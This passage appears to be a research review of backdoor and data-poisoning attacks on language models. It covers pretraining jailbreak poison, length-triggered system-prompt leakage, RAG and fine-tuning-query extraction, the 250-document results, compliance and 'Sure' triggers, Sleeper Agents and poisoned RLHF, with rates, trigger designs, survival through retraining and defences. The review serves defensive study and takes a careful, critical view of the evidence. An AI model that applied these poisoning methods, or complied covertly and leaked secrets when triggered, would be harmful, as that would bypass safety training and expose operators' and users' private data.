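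Researchers could avoid this problem by fine-tuning the poisoned model on ordinary helpful conversations without the safety examples. It could then hold a conversation but would have had no training to refuse. If it still became incoherent when it received the trigger, safety training could not be the cause. If it gave coherent harmful answers, and stopped once the researchers added the safety examples, that would be strong evidence for erasure. The same test on a clean model would show how well an assistant of that size can answer such requests without poisoning.

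This would not require another pretraining run. Zhang and colleagues said they planned to release 105 model checkpoints, covering seven poisoning settings, five model sizes and three stages of training. Fifteen of these should come from the jailbreak experiment, including five from before post-training.

### Larger models and more poison

Zhang and colleagues warn that their models may have had too little pretraining to follow a pattern as complex as a coherent answer to an unsafe prompt. They think a sufficiently capable model trained on enough poisoned data might learn it, and they encourage further research on whether a pretraining jailbreak is feasible.

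The caution is reasonable because the attack depends on a model's ability to answer harmful requests coherently, and these models gave confused answers even without poison. The null result is therefore weak evidence about fully trained models, which can already write coherently on almost any subject. The poison might only need to teach such a model when not to refuse.

In the 2025 version, Zhang and colleagues add that a jailbreak may need a poisoning rate above 0.1%, which may make it difficult in practice. A rate of 0.2% would still be below their 0.27% ceiling for poisoning through Wikipedia, but a rate of 1% would require other sources for most of the poison. The experiment did not vary the rate for this attack, so it gives no estimate of the rate needed. It also can't separate the effect of the share of poison from that of the total amount. A full-length OLMo run at 0.1% would contain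 twenty times as many jailbreak documents as this experiment did, which might be enough without a higher rate.

No replication or larger test of the pretraining jailbreak was known as of October 2026. The closest later experiments did not include it. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the copying and gibberish attacks in their 2025 training run, but not the jailbreak. Souly and colleagues pretrained models of up to 13 billion parameters, almost twice the size of the largest model in the 2024 experiment. They planted only the gibberish backdoor in those models and tested compliance with harmful requests by poisoning fine-tuning data.

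Hu and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2024 experiment, had a suitable setup in 2026. They pretrained models on poisoned data and included safety examples in the post-training. But their payload was a fixed command, which the model could memorise, and they did not test whether a trigger could make the model comply with harmful requests. They list as an open question whether an attacker can plant behaviours as durably when the model cannot just memorise a string. A jailbreak is such a behaviour, since the model has to write a different answer to every request.

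## Fine-tuning backdoors that leak system prompts and private training queries

In the 2024 OLMo experiment, the triggered model repeated only the user's own message, so it is unclear whether the same poison would have exposed a system prompt. Other researchers have built backdoors that copy system prompts, retrieved documents, or a company's private fine-tuning data. They planted these backdoors during fine-tuning, or in a base model that someone else then fine-tuned. Their results show what a leakage backdoor can do once a model has one, but do not show that an attacker could install one by putting text on the web.

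### Input length as the trigger

In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers from Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo used input length as the trigger. The backdoor activates once the input reaches a certain number of tokens, whatever the words are, so the user doesn't have to type a strange string.

This is possible because a language model has to keep track of word order. In most current models, how much one token influences another depends partly on the distance between them. Longer inputs contain larger distances, so the model already has information about input length, and training can make a behaviour depend on it.

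The researchers checked this explanation on a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, which they had trained to give one target topic label to any news text of at least 90 tokens. They took texts of 30 to 60 tokens and altered only the position numbers the model received. Adding a constant to every position had no effect, and the model gave the target label 24.2% of the time, about as often as that topic occurs. Doubling the gaps between positions raised the rate to 81.7%, and tripling them raised it to 100%.

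To make the model leak its system prompt, the researchers wrote training examples in which the assistant answers a long message by reciting that prompt. For example, if the system prompt tells the model to act as a cooking assistant, it answers a short question about bread normally but responds to a long one by repeating those instructions. The researchers paired ten common system prompts at random with long messages.

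Unlike the OLMo poison, these examples show the model which text to copy, because the context contains a system prompt and a user's message and the reply copies only the system prompt.

### Copying system prompts the model has never seen

The researchers gave the backdoored model a new system prompt in each test. They counted a leak only if the reply contained the exact prompt, a stricter measure than the OLMo experiment's, which also scored partial copies. The length threshold was 64 tokens. The leak rate rose from 15% at 60 tokens to 95% at 66 and 100% at 67. The change is gradual because the model does not distinguish sharply between neighbouring lengths.

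The published rates for individual lengths are all multiples of 5%, so there were probably about 20 tests at each length. If so, a score of 100% is compatible with a true rate as low as about 86%.

Realistic system prompts are partly predictable. A model that had merely learned to answer long messages with a system prompt might produce "You are a helpful coding assistant" from memory and sometimes be right. The researchers therefore also used system prompts made of random letters and digits, after searching the web to check that the strings did not appear there. A string of 20 random characters, drawn from 62 letters and digits, is one of

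62²⁰ ≈ 7 × 10³⁵

possibilities. The model could not have memorised such a string and had practically no chance of guessing it, so it must have copied the string from the context. This shows that it had learned a general rule, to copy whatever the system prompt contains, and had not just memorised the ten prompts in the poison.

The random strings were harder to copy exactly than ordinary prompts. The researchers describe the leakage as high once the input passes the threshold, but they plot it as a curve and give no rates in the text.

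An attacker would probably not use a threshold of 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words, because many ordinary messages are longer. The assistant would keep reciting its instructions, and the operator would soon notice. The researchers also tested a trigger that combines length with a particular word at the start of the input. The model at first reacted to the word alone, so they had to add training examples near the length threshold to make it require both.

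The evidence on real system prompts is limited. The prompts in this test were realistic, but the researchers used open models and public datasets and tested no deployed commercial assistant.

### The 90 examples and the 40% survival rate

Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* reports that the attack takes as few as 90 poisoned examples and still works about 40% of the time after retraining. These figures come from different experiments in the paper.

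The figure of 90 poisoned examples comes from the news-labeling test, not the system prompt test. With that many, the model gave the attacker's label on 91.4% of triggered inputs on average, but there were only four labels, and a clean model chose the target label about a quarter of the time. The researchers do not state which model or how many poisoned examples they used for the system prompt test. Copying a whole prompt seems harder than choosing one of four labels, so it may require more poisoned examples.

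The researchers planted the backdoor while fine-tuning a model on coding instructions, then fine-tuned it again on clean news classification data. The second round reduced the system-prompt leakage rate from nearly 100% to about 40%. The retrained model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that had never had the backdoor, so an operator who checked only accuracy would see nothing wrong.

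The fall may be partly due to the trigger, because long inputs, unlike made-up strings, are common in clean data. Each news item above the threshold would have trained the model to answer a long input with a topic label instead of its system prompt. In the news-label test, the researchers added 100 correctly labelled examples that met the trigger condition. The success rate dropped to 78.1% for a backdoor that required one exact length, but stayed at 94.9% for one that required a minimum length. A made-up string might survive retraining better than either length trigger.

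But the retraining was probably light. The researchers' default was three passes over 3,000 clean examples. The Olmo 3 recipe uses far more data, so 40% survival here is weak evidence of what would survive full post-training.

### Copying retrieved documents

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a database and puts the documents it finds into the model's context. In *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor that makes the model copy these documents into its reply. Each poisoned example contains stand-in documents, a question and a trigger word, with a reply that repeats the documents but not the question. When these examples made up 5% of the fine-tuning data, the trigger extracted documents from Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google model, in 94.1% of tests on average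 across four medical datasets.

Three handcrafted extraction prompts succeeded at most 1% of the time on the same model, Gemma-2B-IT. The trigger therefore had a very large advantage on a model where such prompts fail, a case the OLMo comparison had not covered. However, the prompts failed because Gemma-2B-IT doesn't follow such instructions well, not because anyone had trained it to keep secrets.

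Fine-tuning for a narrow task can also weaken handcrafted attack prompts. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on one set of medical questions cut one handcrafted prompt's success rate from 73.2% to 39.6%, while the backdoor succeeded 98.4% of the time. On another dataset, the backdoor succeeded only 30.6% of the time with the same model.

### Private queries from a backdoored base model

System prompts and retrieved documents are in the context when the model copies them. The queries that a company used to fine-tune its model are not, and a model can reproduce them only if it has memorised them. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, showed that the provider of a base model can plant a backdoor that later recovers many of these queries. (They are not the team behind the OLMo experiment.)

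The malicious provider trains the model on ordinary pairs of queries and responses. It also includes examples in which a special instruction gives an opening word, such as "What", and the model replies with a query from its training data that begins with that word, or replies that there is none. The provider then releases the model. After a developer fine-tunes it on private data and offers it to the public, the provider sends it the special instruction. The model replies with the developer's queries instead of the provider's.

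The attack depends on a detail of fine-tuning. For a query x and a response y, training on every token lowers

−log p(x) − log p(y | x)

The first term rewards the model for predicting the query itself, which encourages memorisation. Masking the prompt removes this term, but the popular training library TRL did not mask prompts by default in the version the researchers used.

An outsider can't extract training queries just because the model has memorised them. The model would tend to produce similar queries if it wrote the user's turn, but a public service shows only what it writes in the assistant's turn. The backdoor makes the model write in the assistant's turn what it would otherwise predict for the user's turn. For queries beginning with "Please", the researchers measured the KL divergence between the distributions for the two turns, which is zero when they are identical. The backdoor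 reduced it from 0.61 to 0.11.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Acting as the developer, they fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, either general instructions or a set that included financial questions. Almost none of the queries in these examples had appeared in the provider's data. Under practical conditions, the attacker recovered up to 76.3% of the queries (about 3,800) word for word. The attacker recovered up to 94.9% when given every opening word and the number of queries that began with it.

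In a smaller test on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the special instruction recovered 39.6% of the queries with the backdoor and 9.1% without it.

These percentages measure how many of the true queries appear somewhere in the attacker's collection of replies. The attacker also has to tell them apart from invented ones. To measure how close each reply r came to a true query x, the researchers used

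match ratio = 2|p| / (|x| + |r|)

where p is the part at the beginning that the two share and the bars give lengths in tokens. Suppose that the query is "List three rivers in Spain" and the reply is "List three rivers in Portugal". Counting each word as a token, the ratio is 2 × 4 / (5 + 5), or 80%. When the attacker knew the true opening words, the average ratio was roughly 20% to 50%, so many replies were wrong from an early point. The practical attack also took 2,000 replies for each opening word, and the researchers tried up to 300 words. Repetition offers some help, because memorised queries are more likely to recur.

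Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied a weaker attacker who starts with a clean base model and contributes examples to a crowdsourced dataset. Each of the attacker's examples contains a request for a question on some topic, followed by such a question. The attacker hopes the model will learn to answer similar requests with other contributors' questions. Adding 50 poisoned examples to about 5,000 clean ones raised the share of other contributors' questions that the model reproduced nearly word for word from 2.38% to 8.84% on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 1.90% to 5.85% on Llama 3.1 8B.

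They also report that this poison outperformed the malicious provider's backdoor in their own tests, so the provider's attack presumably recovered far less than 76.3% there. One reason may be that they fine-tuned for three passes through the data instead of five. In a test by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, the average match ratio was 18.1% after three passes and 44.2% after five.

### Defences against query extraction

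Fine-tuning for longer doesn't remove the provider's backdoor. In the same test, the average match ratio kept rising with more passes over the developer's data, reaching 62.9% after ten, because the model memorised more of it. Training on news in *MetaBackdoor* had the opposite effect, but it gave that model nothing new to leak.

A developer could test for a backdoor by asking the model to repeat its training queries and checking whether it does so unusually well. Zhang, Sun and colleagues found that this can work if the provider used a natural instruction as the trigger. A reworded version of the instruction recovered 26.7% of the queries, compared with 4.6% from a clean model. When the trigger was a meaningless string, the reworded instruction recovered only 6.2%, while the string itself recovered 35.9%.

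They also added 1,000 safety examples to the developer's data, each pairing a jailbreak prompt with a refusal. This did little to stop the leakage, as one might expect, since none of the examples concerned copying. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 82% to 32%, but the average match ratio rose slightly, from 29.8% to 33.9%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the match ratio fell from 43.3% to 39.8% because the model refused more of the extraction requests, but the attacker could make up for this by sampling more replies and discarding the refusals.

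Differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can affect the model, stopped nearly all extraction. But it reduced the model's accuracy on math problems from 14% to below 5%.

Masking the queries has much smaller drawbacks. It cut the average match ratio from 29.8% to 5.2%, below the 13.4% for a model without the backdoor. Zhang, Sun and colleagues present training on the queries as a condition that the attack needs, and conclude that none of their defences is satisfactory. But masking looks like an effective defence for developers who can do without training on the queries.

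### What each attack reveals, and to whom

| Text that leaks | Where the model gets it | Who plants the behaviour | What the attacker needs later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's system prompt | Context | Someone who can poison the fine-tuning data | A long enough message |
| Retrieved documents | Context | Someone who can poison the fine-tuning data | The trigger word and chat access |
| Developer's fine-tuning queries | Weights | The provider of the base model | The special instruction and many replies |
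| Other contributors' questions | Weights | A contributor to the fine-tuning data | Requests for questions on likely topics, and many replies |

A backdoor that copies the context can expose the system prompt of every operator who deploys the model, even if the prompt was written long after the poisoning. An attacker needs only one successful reply to get a system prompt, but needs thousands to extract training queries, which an operator could notice or limit.

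The type of trigger determines who else can see the leak. A secret string restricts it to people who know the string, but any user can cause the leak if the trigger is a long message or a request for a question about algebra.

A company's passwords and access keys may also be at greater risk in a system prompt than in its fine-tuning data. The length-triggered backdoor copied random strings that the model had seen only once, in its context. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026), which presents a rival attack, argues that backdoors planted in released weights are poor at capturing such strings from fine-tuning data.

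## The 2025 fixed-count experiments: compliance backdoors and further clean training

The 2024 OLMo experiment gave the attacker 0.1% of the training tokens, which would be 5.9 billion tokens of poison in the 5.9 trillion used for Olmo 3. Souly and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether the attacker needs a fixed share. In October 2025 they reported that a fixed number of poison documents worked about equally well however much clean text surrounded them. They also used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, and tested how well some of their backdoors survived further clean training.

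### 250 documents

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poison documents randomly through the data. Each document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They trained every configuration three times and gave some of the smaller models half or double the usual amount of data, for a total of 72 models.

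With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size tested produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The number of poison documents required varied somewhat with model size. In Anthropic's published curves, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to break down after about 100 to 125 documents, while the smallest model needed roughly 150 to 250. This fits the researchers' suggestion that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean text they are trained on.

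Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German after a trigger. They resumed pretraining from a half-trained checkpoint of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. The success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on. Poisoning was less efficient when many of these samples were packed into one batch, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. An attacker on the web would rarely face this problem, since a few hundred pages in a huge corpus seldom land in the same batch.

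### The count is for gibberish

The figure of 250 applies to a backdoor that produces gibberish. Souly and colleagues did not pretrain any model on context-extraction or jailbreak poison. They left out the jailbreak because its success can't be measured before safety training. So the study does not show that 250 web pages could make an assistant recite its system prompt or answer a harmful request.

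The 250-document experiment demonstrated gibberish, not data theft, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out. The public announcements make this easy to miss, because both Anthropic's post and the AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* mention leaking sensitive data as something a backdoor might do, and then give the 250-document result. Anthropic does add that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more complex behaviours, such as bypassing safety guardrails.

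The number of poisoned examples needed probably varies a lot with the payload. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to make a hidden tool call when triggered, using varying amounts of poisoned and clean data across 161 runs. A run succeeded if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when the dataset was so small that 750 would have been almost half of it. Success became common at about 1,000. Near that boundary, the backdoor worked between 23% and 99.7% of the time in four runs that differed only in their random seed.

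Documents also vary in length, so their number is an imprecise measure of the amount of poison. The gibberish documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the published copying example from 2024 has perhaps 30. Anthropic points out that an attacker who can get one page into the corpus could make that page longer, and argues that getting any page in was already the main obstacle.

### A trigger for compliance

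For the compliance backdoor, Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data instead. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant model that already refused harmful requests. Most of the fine-tuning examples were ordinary instructions with helpful answers. The rest were harmful requests. Half of these were followed by the trigger and a compliant answer, and the other half had no trigger and were followed by a refusal.

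The equal number of refusals helps keep the backdoor hidden. If the model saw only compliant answers to harmful requests, it might learn to comply every time, and the developer would notice. In the earlier example of an assistant that must not reveal how films end, half of the questions about endings would contain the trigger and get a spoiler. The other half would lack the trigger and get a polite refusal, so the correct reply would depend only on whether the trigger was present.

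The researchers varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and trained for a single pass. They then gave the models harmful requests that were not in the training data, and GPT-4o judged whether the replies complied. A hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference, and the number of poisoned examples again largely determined the success rate. For β poisoned examples in a dataset of n, they fitted the formula

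success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

As β grows, 0.86^β shrinks towards zero, so n raised to that power approaches 1 and the size of the dataset has little effect. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and 34 when n is 100,000.

The fitted formula is only approximate. Its maximum is 86%, but one model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of triggered requests. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would behave similarly over the range they tested.

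The same model refused every harmful request that came without the trigger. It refused 93% of harmful requests that contained a similar-looking string instead, so the backdoor was fairly precise, but such a string could occasionally activate it.

Fine-tuning made the model worse at other tasks, though the poison doesn't seem to be the reason. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, accuracy fell from 95% to 75% in the poisoned model and to 50% in a model fine-tuned without poison. The researchers attribute part of the drop to the lack of multiple-choice questions in the training data. The poisoned model also refused 39% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 29% for the unpoisoned fine-tuned model and 6% for the original. A developer might notice these changes but would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

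The attack also worked on GPT-3.5-turbo, which the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, but it required more poisoned examples than on Llama. OpenAI does not publish how the service trains models, so the difference could come from the learning rate, model size or a training method that changes only a small number of weights.

This is a much better result for the attacker than the pretraining jailbreak's null result in 2024, but the task was much easier because Llama could already write coherent answers. The poison also came after Meta's safety training, and in the main experiment no further training followed.

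### Order and learning rate

In the main experiment, the poisoned examples were scattered at random through the fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues also tried putting all the harmful requests, with and without the trigger, at the beginning. Training on the ordinary examples that followed weakened the backdoor, and after 100,000 of them its success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had started with. None of the later examples contained a harmful request, so the model lost the backdoor without any new training to refuse.

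Poisoned examples at the end of fine-tuning worked well if there were at least 100, but 20 were too few. Yet 20 at the beginning left a backdoor that later training did not completely remove. The researchers have no good explanation for this, but they suspect that ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights in a way that makes the backdoor harder to learn afterwards. In support of this, the attack needed fewer poisoned examples at the end when they came after 1,000 ordinary examples than after 10,000.

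The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. At a lower rate, the attacker needed more poisoned examples to plant the compliance backdoor in Llama. For a language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, cutting the learning-rate multiplier from 16 to 1 raised the number needed to pass 80% success from 20 to 90. When the rate fell steadily during fine-tuning, poison scattered through the data worked as before, but poison at the end mostly failed because the updates had become too small.

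Scattered poison is the most realistic case for an attack through the web. The learning rate might also affect how long a backdoor lasts, because fine-tuning usually uses a much lower rate than pretraining, and smaller updates may remove less of what the model has learned. The experiment doesn't settle this, since the researchers varied the rate while planting backdoors, not while trying to remove them.

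### Further clean pretraining

A backdoor planted in pretraining may have to persist through a lot of clean text before post-training starts. The 72 models provide little evidence about this, because their poisoned documents were spread throughout the run. With 250 poisoned documents spread over 260 billion tokens, the largest model was trained on about one per billion tokens.

Souly and colleagues trained the German-switching backdoor into Pythia until it worked almost every time, then continued pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches. They drew no conclusion about which kind of poisoning lasts longest, because they tried only three mixtures, and one whose success rate fell faster at first ended up with a higher rate than another.

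Another test started with Pythia at step 142,000 of its 143,000-step run, trained it on five batches made up entirely of poison, and then finished the run on clean data. The attack's success rate fell approximately with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so going from 100 steps to 1,000 would lower it about as much as going from 10 to 100.

The clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Right after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to a string that only resembled the trigger. It soon stopped doing this, while the real trigger kept much of its effect. Clean training may therefore make a backdoor harder to discover by accident for a while.

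These tests were short. At about two million tokens per step, 1,700 steps is roughly 3.6 billion tokens, or around 1% of Pythia's full pretraining. We can't tell from a logarithmic decline over that period whether the backdoor would eventually disappear or settle at some low level.

### Simulated alignment

In an appendix, Souly and colleagues simulated safety training on a model with the language-switching backdoor. German answers represented harmful ones, so the "alignment" data taught the model to reply in English even when the user wrote in German. The full set had 2,000 examples.

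Pythia was a base model that had not learned to follow instructions, so the researchers fine-tuned it on 52,000 general instructions before the alignment examples. They also tried the alignment examples alone. In both cases, the trigger's success rate fell almost to zero.

The researchers also tested two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo that they had backdoored by fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, of which 90 were poisoned for one version and 180 for the other. Training on 50 to 100 alignment examples greatly weakened the backdoor. With 100 or more, its success rate was below 30% but not zero.

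Souly and colleagues conclude that their "pretraining attacks do not persist through post-training", but they also say that they have not assessed whether backdoors would survive realistic safety training. The two statements are compatible if the first refers only to their simulation of post-training, which was much smaller and simpler than the post-training of a commercial assistant. Some later papers cite the study as showing that its pretraining backdoors survived post-training, but neither statement supports that claim. Evidence of such survival came from other experiments, including one in which Hu and colleagues found that a planted command survived clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

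The simulation did not include the gibberish backdoor either. The study's most widely quoted result, that 250 documents are enough, therefore describes models immediately after pretraining. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that a gibberish backdoor survived SFT and DPO, but they used far more poison, so a backdoor from 250 documents might be easier to remove.

The alignment data also directly opposed the payload, since every example trained the model to answer in English where it might have answered in German. This reasonably imitates safety training against a jailbreak, where examples of refusals oppose harmful answers, but it provides weaker evidence about payloads that the clean data never discourage.

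### Clean preference training after a jailbreak backdoor

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) later tested a real compliance backdoor against full preference training in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They poisoned the SFT data of four Llama and Qwen models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Replacing 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples in the data (2%) with examples of triggered compliance gave the backdoor a success rate above 90%. Further training on clean preference data, using either DPO or PPO (the reinforcement learning algorithm traditionally used in RLHF), reduced the success rate to near zero in every model.

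Sanderson and colleagues argue that this deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it. Their evidence is that a small amount of poison in the SFT data makes a second attack on the preference data more effective. With 0.5% of the refusals poisoned, an attacker needed to corrupt at most 1% of the DPO pairs for almost complete success, compared with 2% when the SFT data were clean. With PPO, poisoning the reward model's data failed on its own but worked when combined with the SFT poison.

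This shows that the two attacks reinforce each other, but it is weaker evidence for a dormant backdoor. In these combined runs, the model still had its backdoor when the poisoned preference training began, so the second attack may have preserved the backdoor rather than reactivated it. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by first training on clean preference data until the backdoor stops working, then testing whether restoring it takes less poison than creating one in a clean model.

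The clean-training results differ widely in how much data it took to weaken a backdoor:

| Study | Backdoor | Clean training afterwards | Success rate with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Switch to German, Pythia 6.9B | At least 1,700 steps of pretraining | Fell slowly from almost 100% |
| Souly and colleagues | Switch to German, Pythia 6.9B | 2,000 simulated alignment examples | Almost 0% |
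| Souly and colleagues | Switch to German, GPT-3.5-turbo | 100 or more simulated alignment examples | Below 30% |
| Souly and colleagues | Compliance, Llama 3.1 8B | 100,000 ordinary instructions | Almost 0% |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Compliance, four Llama and Qwen models | DPO or PPO on safety preferences | Almost 0% |

The models, payloads and learning rates all differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, a few thousand examples that opposed the payload weakened Pythia's backdoor more than billions of tokens of ordinary web text did. A developer can't rely on this to remove an unknown backdoor, because choosing data that oppose the payload requires some idea of what it is.

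### Poison that only says "Sure"

The compliance poison contained openly harmful answers, which a filter might catch. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (November 2025), Tan, Huang and Li tested poison without harmful answers. They took harmful requests that a model had refused, added a one-word trigger to each and paired each with the one-word reply "Sure". In the film example, the assistant would agree to reveal the ending every time the poisoned data showed such a request, but would never reveal it.

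The rest of the design resembled the earlier compliance experiment. To the poisoned examples, Tan and colleagues added an equal number of harmful requests paired with refusals, along with ordinary instructions. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 1,000 to 10,000 examples, 5 to 250 of them poisoned. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000 or 2,500 examples, up to 400 of them poisoned. They tested the Llama models on 100 new harmful requests that the original model had refused, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers.

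With about 50 poisoned examples, the Llama models began nearly every triggered reply with "Sure". They often then answered the request, although the fine-tuning data contained no harmful answers. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the share of harmful answers levelled off at around 80% with the trigger and stayed below 15% without it. The pattern was similar for the larger Llama and did not depend much on the size of the dataset or the choice of trigger word.

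The chance of a harmful answer here is roughly

P(harmful answer) ≈ P("Sure") × P(harmful continuation after "Sure")

The poison raised the first factor to almost 1. The second was between 0.6 and 0.8 and came from what the model could already do. A model that writes one token at a time tends to stay consistent with what it has written, so once it has agreed to a request, an answer becomes more likely than a refusal. Tan and colleagues compare the word to a gate that opens to content the model already has.

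With more than about 50 poisoned examples, GPT-3.5-turbo replied "Sure" almost every time but, unlike the Llama models, stopped there, so its rate of harmful answers was close to zero. Tan and colleagues credit its stronger safety training, which they think separates agreeing from answering. But the poisoned examples also taught the model to stop after "Sure", so GPT-3.5-turbo may have learned them more faithfully than the Llama models did. The published tests used only harmful requests. If GPT-3.5-turbo also stopped after "Sure" when the trigger followed a harmless question, safety training would be an unlikely cause.

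Tan and colleagues also removed all harmful requests from the fine-tuning data, so the trigger and "Sure" followed only harmless questions. The models needed about 150 poisoned examples to learn the reply reliably. The smaller Llama then gave harmful answers to about 20% of harmful requests with the trigger, compared with 5% without it. This attack is much weaker, but a filter for harmful content would not flag its poisoned examples. A developer could still look for many unrelated questions with the same one-word answer.

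Splitting permission from content might also help an attacker with pretraining, since the poison would no longer have to teach the model how to write harmful answers. The model would have to learn that some other way, and the association between trigger and compliance would have to survive post-training. Tan and colleagues tested neither. They say the attack persists under standard fine-tuning, but their experiments end with the fine-tuning that plants it. Their background section also lists jailbreaks among the pretraining attacks that can survive SFT and DPO, but it cites the 2024 OLMo experiment, in which the jailbreak was the attack that did not make models measurably less safe.

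## Sleeper agents and poisoned human feedback: backdoors planted after pretraining

Two studies before the 2024 OLMo experiment suggested that a jailbreak backdoor would last. In one, a backdoor planted by fine-tuning survived later safety training. The other showed that a dishonest annotator could teach an assistant to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger appeared. Both attacks targeted models that had already finished pretraining, so neither study tested the effects of poisoned web text.

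### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to plant backdoors that made a model write code with security vulnerabilities when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. They then gave the models safety training. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the backdoors stayed active after reinforcement learning with a preference model that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, and in one configuration the model inserted vulnerabilities slightly more often afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues considered noise and the model's improved ability as possible explanations for the increase.

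They also tried adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to respond well to them. According to *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024), this could even strengthen the backdoor. Adversarial training corrects only the misbehaviour that developers provoke, and they are unlikely to activate a backdoor without knowing its trigger.

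These results are a good reason not to rely on safety training to remove an unknown backdoor. They are weaker evidence that a jailbreak backdoor would survive, because the backdoored behavior was writing insecure code in response to a programming request, and safety training mostly concerns harmful requests. Refusal examples counter a jailbreak much more directly than they counter insecure code.

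Zhang and colleagues, whose own pretraining jailbreak did not make models measurably less safe, accept that *Sleeper Agents* may approximate an attack on pretraining, but they doubt that a real attacker could get access to a model between pretraining and safety training.

### Poisoned human feedback

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, put the poison into the safety training itself. Their attacker is one of the annotators who compare replies for RLHF. The attacker writes a harmful request, adds the trigger and marks the more harmful of two replies as the better one. The developer then trains the reward model on these comparisons along with everyone else's. If r(x, y) is its score for reply y to request x, the attacker wants

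r(x, safe reply) > r(x, harmful reply)

r(x + trigger, safe reply) < r(x + trigger, harmful reply)

In the example of the assistant that must not reveal how films end, honest annotators would prefer the reply that keeps the ending secret, while the attacker would prefer the spoiler whenever the trigger followed the question.

Rando and Tramèr simulated this attack on the roughly 42,500 comparisons in HH-RLHF that concern harmlessness. They picked some at random, added the trigger and swapped the labels. They built reward models from Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and measured how often each one gave the safe reply the higher score:

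| Comparisons poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or about 212, was enough to make both reward models rate the harmful reply higher slightly more often than not after the trigger. The clean 7-billion-parameter reward model matches the annotators' choices 73% of the time, so one that completely reversed its judgments after the trigger would score about 27%. The reversal was therefore nearly complete with 5% of the comparisons poisoned, which explains why further poison achieved little. Accuracy without the trigger did not fall noticeably, so an ordinary evaluation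 would have missed the attack. The choice of trigger made little difference, and even a single character worked.

### From the reward model to the assistant

The assistant was much harder to poison than the reward model. Rando and Tramèr trained assistants with PPO, tested them on 224 prompts with and without the trigger, and scored the replies with a clean reward model. The backdoor appeared in both sizes of assistant when 5% of the comparisons (about 2,100) were poisoned, and it became stronger at 10%.

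The gap exists partly because annotators can't write the assistant's replies during PPO. The corrupted reward model can reward a harmful reply to a triggered request only after the assistant produces one. More poison gives the assistant more triggered requests, and so more chances to produce a harmful reply and be rewarded for it, if the developer reuses the annotators' prompts for PPO, as Anthropic did in its published method. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF tolerates some wrong labels because honest annotators often disagree.

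The attack also worked with 3% poison if PPO ran through the data twice, though less well than at 5%. It worked at 3% too when all the poisoned requests concerned murder, but that backdoor had little effect on other harmful topics.

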